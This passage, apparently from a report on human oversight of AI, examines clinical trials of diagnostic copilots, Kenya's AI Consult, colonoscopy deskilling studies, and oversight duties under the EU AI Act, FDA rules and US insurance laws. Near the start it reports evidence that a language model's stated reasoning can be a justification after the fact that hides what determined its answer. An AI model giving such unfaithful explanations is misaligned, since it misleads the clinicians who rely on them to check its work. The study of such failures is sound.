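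Another problem with written explanations is that they persuade doctors. Bokov and colleagues cite a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors. Bokov and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's stated reasoning can be a justification after the fact that omits the information that determined its answer. A doctor who checks such an explanation step by step may therefore not be checking how the model reached its answer.

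### A copilot that listens to the consultation

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians in Madrid spoke with simulated patients played by a language model. This was closer to a real visit than reading vignettes, because the physicians could ask the patients questions. In 140 of the 260 consultations, a separate AI system listened to the conversation and continually updated a list of likely diagnoses, along with questions to ask and examinations to carry out. In the other 120, the physicians worked without it. In every consultation, they could submit up to three diagnoses, and the main measure was whether any was correct.

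The adjusted share of consultations with a correct diagnosis was 74.6% with the copilot and 62.3% without it. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the physicians couldn't look anything up with or without the copilot, so the gain over doctors using ordinary reference works may be smaller. When the researchers counted only the physician's first choice, the advantage shrank to 9 points and could have been due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the copilot. One author works for the company that makes it.

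The trial was also designed to detect overreliance. The AI's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where physicians could see it, and in 29 of those (57%) the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion. The system also ran in the background of the unassisted consultations, where physicians could not see its suggestions. It was wrong in 47 of these, and physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of them (40%). The AI's influence therefore may not explain all 29 matches, since the same misleading symptoms can lead doctors and software to the same wrong diagnosis independently.

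The copilot can account only for the excess over that 40%. After adjustment, the excess was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the trial can't establish that the copilot caused overreliance. An effect of 17 points would matter in a clinic, but about 100 cases were too few to confirm or exclude it. A study that simply counts how often doctors agree with wrong advice will overstate automation bias, because it includes errors they would have made without the advice.

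The copilot raised accuracy by about 44 points in the most difficult quarter of cases, while physicians did about 8 points better without it in the easiest quarter. This is weaker evidence for keeping the AI out of simple cases than it looks, because the researchers defined a difficult case as one that unassisted physicians in the same trial got wrong. Some cases counted as difficult only because a few of those physicians were unlucky, and the assisted group would look better on them even if the AI contributed nothing. Similarly, some cases counted as easy only because a few unassisted physicians were lucky, which makes that group look better on the easy cases. Cusacovich and colleagues treat the result as a hypothesis for later studies.

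*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no sign of doctors adopting AI output wholesale. The trial compared the notes doctors wrote after consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier told the two sets apart barely better than chance, and the doctors' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence that the doctors did not copy the chatbot, but weaker evidence that they supervised it well, because doctors who ignored it entirely, even when it was right, would have written the same notes.

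### AI Consult, which checks the clinician

In all these experiments except the second-opinion arm of Everett's trial, doctors had the AI's suggestions before they settled on an answer. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, reversed the order for its tool AI Consult. The clinician first examines the patient and records the findings and decisions, and a language model then checks them for mistakes.

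Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and treat every kind of complaint, often with no senior colleague to ask. In the tool's first version, they had to press a button to get feedback. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, they did so in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months in 2024. The clinicians who most need a check may not realise they need one, so a tool that gives feedback only on request will miss some of them.

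Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version, which runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes a key part of the electronic record, such as the patient's complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means it found no problem, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a possible danger to the patient and opens a window that the clinician must read and acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician may still keep the original decision. In one example, a red alert led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic.

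Deciding when to interrupt clinicians was hard. Those who see too many alerts start dismissing them unread (alert fatigue). Early versions gave a red alert whenever the notes lacked some detail of the patient's history. These details were often relevant, but recording them all would have required far more writing than the clinics were used to, so Penda relaxed the rule. It kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis.

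The timing of warnings also mattered. Penda first tried checking the record when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. A warning is harder to follow once a person has committed to a decision in front of someone else.

This arrangement avoids several of the difficulties Bainbridge described. The software checks the hundredth record of the day as closely as the first, and the clinician forms a view before any advice appears. But the model receives only what the clinician has typed, so it can't flag a rash that nobody recorded, whereas the Madrid copilot at least picked up what the patient said. A green tick could also encourage omission errors if clinicians come to treat it as proof that the plan is sound.

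### Fewer errors in the records, no clear change in patients

Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Most of the authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, so both organisations had an interest in the result. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial in the same network, run from April to July 2025. Some of its authors were Penda staff, but the panel of physicians who judged whether treatment had failed did not know which clinicians had the tool.

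| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits, 106 clinicians | 9,691 patients, 103 clinical officers |
| Main measure | Errors that physicians found in a sample of visit records | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without, no significant difference |

The first measure depends on the written record. If an alert prompts clinicians to write down a question they had already asked, the record improves but the patient's care stays the same. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, which may partly reflect fuller notes. Fuller notes are a less likely explanation for the reduction in treatment errors, because a wrong medicine on the record usually means that the clinician prescribed it. Ratings by language models showed a larger benefit than physicians'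 ratings did, including 22% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1, which is a reason for caution about using one model to grade the help another has given.

The second measure was whether treatment failed. Research assistants telephoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment had failed if patients came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Before adjustment, failure was slightly more common with AI, but clinicians with and without AI were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to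 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though anything from 13 fewer to one more would fit the data.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Korom and colleagues calculate that AI Consult prevents one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. With the percentages, those figures imply that without AI about a third of visits had a diagnostic error and more than half had a treatment error. Yet only about 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Alastair Denniston, a co-author of the trial, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have an illness that will pass whatever the clinician prescribes. Some mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, cause harm long after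 14 days.

Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was ambitious. If failures had fallen by the same 13% as treatment errors, the rate would have dropped only to about 1.7%, and by the standard formula a trial would need well over 100,000 patients to detect that change reliably. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the other died or went into hospital, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. This is reassuring, but if the tool seriously harmed one patient in 10,000, there would probably have been no such case among the 4,693 patients analysed in the AI group.

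Some of the trial's smaller results favour the tool. Physicians who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans higher in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient in that group, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run. But clinicians with the tool were no more likely to prescribe antibiotics correctly, so the saving may have come from cheaper drugs.

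### Good advice that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel to review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

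The physicians in Qazi's study accepted advice they should have rejected, while the clinicians in Kenya mostly failed to act fully on advice the panel thought sound. The order of work may explain part of the difference, because it is easier to adopt the AI's answer before making a decision than to give up a decision already made. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes, which left little time to reconsider. Some clinicians may also have had reasons the panel could not see in the record, such as a patient who refused a test or could not pay for it.

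The software prevents an error only if it flags the problem and the clinician then corrects it. If a tool flagged 60% of serious errors, for instance, and clinicians corrected a third of those, 80% would remain. Nobody has measured what share of serious errors AI Consult flagged in the trial, because the panel reviewed only red alerts and not the errors that the tool marked green.

Judging by the panel's ratings, patients would benefit if clinicians followed more of the red alerts. But if clinicians were required to follow every alert, they could no longer reject the 4% that contain bad advice. Penda instead began actively encouraging clinicians to use the tool, and Korom and colleagues report that the tool's effect then grew. Agweyu and colleagues added no such incentives, which may be one reason clinicians in their study followed so few alerts in full.

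Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer alerts. The first check in each visit took place before the clinician had seen any advice on that patient, and the share of visits in which it came back red fell from 45% to 35% during the earlier study. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool was improving the clinicians' own practice, but the clinicians may only have learned which boxes to fill in to avoid an alert. Switching the tool off for a while and having physicians rate the clinicians' decisions would help to distinguish these explanations.

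## Endoscopists' performance when the AI is switched off

Researchers can test whether doctors have come to depend on an AI by switching it off and measuring how well they work alone. They have done this in colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera on a flexible tube through the bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing it. The doctor looks mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer and that the doctor can remove before they do. Endoscopists miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*.

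The AI analyses the live video and marks anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the lining. The endoscopist decides whether the mark is right and what to remove. The endoscopist also steers the camera, so the software can't mark a growth left hidden behind a fold.

Hospitals judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The rate also depends on the patients' age and sex, because older people and men have more adenomas.

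### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

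| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Examinations that found an adenoma or cancer | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). It fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved. The number of advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) found per examination stayed the same, and the doctors found eight cancers afterwards compared with six before. Advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare, so a study of this size could easily fail to show a real decline.

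### Patients, workload and time

Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra work may have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic examinations. If these replaced screening examinations, the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of examinations in the study.

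The suspension may have mattered more because it changed who the patients were. People who had been waiting for an appointment may have been less urgent cases, with fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, which barely changed the result. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) thinks that differences between the patients probably remain. She also points out that the study has no withdrawal times, which would have shown whether doctors were spending less time looking.

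The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that those rates may have been high partly by chance. That would not easily explain why rates also fell at the other two centres.

The results with AI on make the study harder to interpret. Even with the software's help, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. A previous randomised trial found that this software raises the detection rate by about a fifth. If it did so here, doctors who had lost no skill would have had a detection rate of about 21% in the same patients without it, close to the doctors' actual rate of 22.4% with the AI off. On that calculation, the patients or the working conditions had changed and the doctors had lost no skill.

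Budzyń and colleagues suspect instead that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials also used AI on some patients and may have become worse at working without it.

A study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US Veterans Health Administration facilities randomly assigned AI to some facilities and compared them with facilities that had none. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. AI therefore seems to help even compared with doctors whose skills it had no chance to erode. This makes it less likely that the benefit in earlier trials was an illusion, but nobody measured how the doctors at the 42 facilities performed with the software off.

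### Lost skill or reduced effort

Budzyń and colleagues also considered whether the doctors' skills might have drifted for reasons unrelated to AI. They thought this unlikely, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. But the same argument counts against the idea that AI weakened their skills in that time. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that Osmani raised this doubt too.

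Budzyń and colleagues propose an explanation that is mostly about effort. Doctors who get used to AI support may feel less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when AI was on. If doctors keep that habit when AI is off, they will find fewer adenomas even though they still know what one looks like. Whether doctors lose attention or skill makes no difference to the patient, but they can probably regain attention much faster.

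When other doctors wrote to the journal about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had designed it to generate hypotheses. Sánchez also treats the finding as a signal that needs confirmation.

### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Doctors can judge a polyp's size by eye, without waiting for laboratory results.

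| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's performance after AI differed significantly from its performance before. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often than at the start and three less often. But the confidence interval for this group runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so the study can't exclude a decline nearly as large as the Polish one. The experienced doctors also did no better while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it, which would have given them little opportunity to become dependent on it.

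Pedersen and colleagues attribute the difference from the Polish results to timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once the AI is gone, which would be consistent with a lapse of attention.

This explanation doesn't account for the Japanese results. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues describe a hospital that installed AI in half of its colonoscopy rooms and tracked detection in both kinds of room for three years. They analysed 4,712 patients, who were examined by 53 endoscopists according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). The hospital kept using AI throughout, as in Poland, but detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving without AI, and the others showed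 no significant change.

Three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that calls the study reassuring, also notes that it took place at a single hospital and that people who had developed the AI were on the research team. (The editorial wrongly suggests that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced endoscopists. That study had none.)

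Together, the three studies don't establish that AI makes experienced endoscopists worse. The Polish result is a reason to measure unaided performance wherever hospitals introduce AI, but it is too weak to predict a six-point fall elsewhere.

### What a loss of skill would do to supervision

An endoscopist who works with AI supervises it by dismissing false marks and finding the adenomas it misses. Finding the missed ones requires the same ability as working alone. Suppose the AI marks 900 of every 1,000 adenomas, the doctor accepts all the correct marks, and the doctor can find 75% of adenomas unaided, whether or not the AI marks them. The doctor then catches 75 of the AI's 100 misses. If the doctor's unaided ability falls to 60%, the number caught falls to 60:

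| Adenomas missed per 1,000 | Doctor finds 75% unaided | Doctor finds 60% unaided |
|---|---|---|
| With AI | 25 | 40 |
| Without AI | 250 | 400 |

If a hospital monitored only AI-assisted examinations, its detection rate would fall from 97.5% to 96%, and it might not notice the change. But the doctors' own catch rate would have fallen by a fifth, and they would miss 150 more adenomas per 1,000 whenever the software was unavailable. In practice, the growths that the AI misses are probably harder for people to see too, so the catch rate would be lower in both columns.

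In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, one of the letters about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) don't regard a decline in unaided skill as harmful in itself and prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can concentrate on others, such as exposing the whole lining to the camera. They compare this to the use of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a fair point about skills that nobody needs any more, but an endoscopist who has to notice the AI's misses must still be able to spot an adenoma.

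### Trainees who learn with AI

When a doctor loses a skill, a hospital can compare the doctor's current results with earlier ones and may be able to restore the skill through practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI has no earlier results without it. The trainee's good scores with the software on could come from their own ability or from following the software's marks, and the hospital can't tell which until it switches the software off.

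AI can raise trainees' detection rates. The less experienced Norwegian endoscopists found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with it, up from 31.9% without it, and *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a randomised trial, also found a benefit for junior endoscopists. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that an editorial on the Veterans study warned that AI could become a crutch, hiding a trainee's lack of skill until the AI is removed. Jason Dominitz, who led the Veterans study, asks whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps.

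The best evidence on this comes from the Norwegian study, but it is thin. When the AI was removed, the less experienced group scored 36.3%, higher than at the start, but their patients were older by then, and the improvement disappeared after adjustment. The group had also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which might be expected to improve their performance. The lack of change could mean that they had already plateaued or that relying on AI had held them back. Only a comparison group that trained without AI could show which. The result is even less certain because three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

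Each of these doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began, and the Japanese study excluded examinations by novices. None of the three studies therefore followed anyone who learned colonoscopy with AI from the first day. Pedersen and colleagues nonetheless recommend giving AI to trainees first, because they benefit most while it is on. That is sensible if the aim is to find more polyps in the short term, but it also exposes the people with the least established skills to any loss of skill that AI causes.

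### Scheduled work without AI

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI off, in routine work or on a simulator, and separate monitoring of each doctor's results with and without it. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, want AI-free sessions for trainees, formal tests of competence and specific teaching on the flat growths that AI may be less good at finding. Bainbridge recommended much the same for industrial operators in 1983. None of the letters reports testing whether such practice preserves skill in colonoscopy.

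The existing studies offer conflicting indirect evidence. The Polish doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI after its introduction, far more than any hospital is likely to schedule for practice, and their unaided detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, working without it on alternate days was not enough to prevent it. Detection did not decline at the Japanese hospital, which had AI in half of its rooms. In both places, however, the examinations without AI were ordinary work rather than training sessions in which someone showed the doctors what they had missed.

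Practising without AI on patients also puts them at risk. If AI raises the detection rate by about five percentage points, as the Veterans figures suggest, then in every 100 examinations done without it, doctors will find no adenoma in about five patients in whom they would have found at least one with AI. Those adenomas may be mostly small, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown that AI-assisted colonoscopy reduces cancer cases or deaths. Still, simulators and recorded videos would let doctors practise without the risk.

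Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors switch between working with and without AI. To test regular practice without AI as a remedy, researchers would have to give AI to all the doctors, randomly assign some to that practice, and compare everyone's unaided detection a year or more later. Comparisons with doctors who have never used AI will become harder to arrange. The Veterans Health Administration has already used its results to justify buying the software for all its facilities, including those that served as the comparison group.

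## Legal duties of oversight in the EU AI Act and US medical rules

A European hospital that buys software to read mammograms will soon have a legal duty to assign competent people to oversee it. The duty comes from the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Its main rules on human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. The United States has no equivalent federal law, so oversight there depends on separate rules about medical devices, insurance and negligence.

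### Which systems the EU rules cover

Most medical AI is high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a system is automatically high-risk if EU device law covers it and requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most software for reading scans or supporting a diagnosis. The main exceptions are low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves.

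The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk whether or not device law applies. The European Commission's example is a system that a public authority uses to evaluate who is eligible for preventive screening, such as mammograms.

Another listed use is helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a tool as high-risk if it drafts judgments or selects precedents by analysing the facts. It excludes tools that search case law by keyword, transcribe hearings or polish the style of a finished judgment. It also excludes software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft missed, provided the software doesn't suggest the answers. Like AI Consult in Kenya, such software checks a decision the professional has already made.

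This category covers judges but not the lawyers who appear before them. A law firm that drafts a brief with a chatbot therefore has no high-risk duties, though its lawyers still have a professional duty to check their citations. A scientist who drafts a paper with a chatbot has no high-risk duties either. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so soldiers are subject to separate rules on weapons.

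### Article 14: what the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the provider's duties. Under its first two paragraphs, the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The third paragraph requires safeguards that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build these in or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The software in the MASAI trial, for instance, had a built-in safeguard that hid its marks until the radiologist chose to see them. A hospital has to organise other safeguards itself, such as a second reading of the highest-scoring mammograms.

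The fourth paragraph lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples here apply it to mammography:

| Clause | The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know which kinds of cancer it tends to miss |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Notice the temptation to skim an image with a low score |
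| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that most women with the top score have no cancer |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Recall a woman whom the software scored low |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Switch it off when a new scanner produces absurd scores |

Clause (b) is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but it requires only awareness of it. The trained physicians in Pakistan still followed planted errors. A provider might satisfy the clause with a clear warning that barely changes what the overseer does.

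The fifth paragraph of Article 14 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out faces on security cameras. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because reviewers can each leave the checking to somebody else, as the partners who reviewed the Chicago brief did. The EDPS distinguishes a second reviewer who sees the first decision from one who judges the case without knowing it. Only the second arrangement prevents the first reviewer from influencing the other, and Article 14 doesn't clearly require it.

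EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate. These authorities are obvious customers for the software it covers, so the exception could remove much of the protection. Article 14 has no two-person rule for medicine or the courts.

### Article 26: what the deployer must organise

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act sets out the deployer's main duty, which is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

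Articles 14 and 26 together cover information, competence and authority, three of the four conditions for meaningful supervision. Neither mentions the fourth, time. A regulator could interpret "support" to include it, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and review time is easy to cut.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the professional association IAPP, reports that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to prove oversight. A chart shows who is assigned to oversee a system, but not whether they are allowed to overrule it. Poland's employment advisers would have appeared on such a chart, even those whose managers forbade them to override the algorithm.

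Article 4 places a separate duty on employers whose staff use any AI system, including a law firm's chatbot. Employers originally had to ensure that staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and they are explicitly not required to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

### Whether anyone must prove that oversight works

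Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require that human oversight be possible and that suitable people do it, but they set no minimum share of the system's errors that those people must catch. Suppose a hospital buys software with a clear display and an override button, and assigns a trained radiologist who is free to disagree with it. If she catches one in five of the cancers the software misses, neither article expressly requires the hospital or the provider to find that out.

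The EU AI Act could be read more strictly. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems to choose suitable measures against risk. A regulator could argue that a provider who relies on human review as such a measure must test the review as well. That reading would be sensible, but a provider could reply that legislators would have required such a test explicitly if they had wanted one.

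The EDPS, which states that its analysis is not a legal interpretation, sets the higher standard because it counts oversight as effective only if outcomes improve. It also warns that regulations based on simple assumptions about oversight can leave providers and deployers with unclear duties. One such assumption is that a human reviewer will correct unfairness. The EDPS describes an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some of them with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was designed to reduce discrimination and another was not. The professionals could reject discriminatory advice, as clause (d) requires, but they were no more likely to follow the fair version than the other, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

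*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between testing oversight with checklists, which are simple but may approve oversight that doesn't work, and with experiments, which are costly and depend heavily on the setting. As with the mammography experiments, experimental results may not carry over to ordinary work.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends regular external audits of how much reviewers rely on the system. An audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence that officers approve recommendations without checking them, because they should agree that often with a system that is right 95% of the time. The auditor needs to know what officers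 did when the system was wrong.

Airports test security screeners with software called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and records whether the screener notices. A hospital could similarly estimate how often its staff catch AI errors by adding old scans to the day's work, each with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI result, as long as it kept these tests out of real patients' records. The AI Act does not specifically require such an estimate.

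### Later deadlines and missing standards

The high-risk rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. For the listed uses, such as assisting judges or deciding who is eligible for a mammogram, it moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including systems that read mammograms, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

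The EU gave late technical standards as one of its reasons. Standards turn general requirements into specifications, and a provider that follows an officially recognised one is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies have drafted one, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Until a standard is finished, each provider must decide what "effectively overseen" means. A finished standard may not help much if it requires only design features and documents, because a provider could then meet it without showing that reviewers catch errors.

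A model already on the market before its deadline stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies. A private clinic could therefore install such a model in 2029, and neither the clinic nor the provider would have duties under Articles 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

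Medical devices may also face lighter requirements. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's association, wanted device law to be the only route for these requirements and complained that industrial AI had won an exemption while medical devices had not. But the Omnibus requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where equivalent device rules can limit AI Act requirements. The Commission may limit Article 14 in this way, but not Article 26. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, it would move medical devices to a part of the Act under which only a few provisions apply to them.

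### The FDA's independent-review criterion

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision support software that meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support or advise a health professional rather than a patient. It must also enable the professional to "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

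Mammography and colonoscopy software fails the first criterion, so it remains regulated no matter how well its output is explained. A language model that reads a doctor's notes and suggests a diagnosis could be exempt. Its maker would not have to show the FDA that it works before selling it, so the clinician's review would partly replace the FDA's.

This criterion is reasonable for simple tools. If software recommends a lower dose because a patient's kidney function is below a threshold, and links to the guideline, the doctor can check the test result and the guideline in a minute. A language model is harder to review, because its stated reasoning may not show what determined its answer. The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to let clinicians do. Like Article 14, it does not require evidence that they actually review the basis for a recommendation, or that they catch errors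 when they do.

In 2022 guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives one answer instead of a list of options, and when the clinician has to act urgently. The agency relaxed its position on single answers in January 2026. Under the new guidance, it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for time-critical decisions still doesn't qualify, because the clinician has no time to review it.

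The change removes an artificial requirement, since adding bad options to a list doesn't help anyone. But in practice the software has to determine whether only one option is appropriate. If it gets this wrong, the doctor sees one confident-sounding answer without the alternatives that might have raised a doubt.

### Insurance denials signed in about a second

American health insurers also rely on doctors' signatures. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to flag claims where the test or procedure didn't match its approved list for the diagnosis. Cigna's doctors then signed off the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he and his colleagues simply clicked and submitted, 50 cases at a time.

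Cigna disputed the account, saying that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and that it was used for routine claims after patients had already received care. Those points affect how much harm the denials did, but not whether doctors meaningfully reviewed the claims. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At that average, a doctor who spent two minutes reading one file in every hundred would have had no time for the other 99.

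Several states have since passed laws on automated denials. California's, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other competent health professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, and bars AI tools from denying care as medically unnecessary. A doctor could still approve a tool's recommendation without examining the case. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, addresses this more directly. The insurer's medical director must review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This rules out signing denials in batches, but the law sets no minimum review time, and an outsider would need the insurer's records to check whether the judgement was independent.

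### Utah's pilot without prior review

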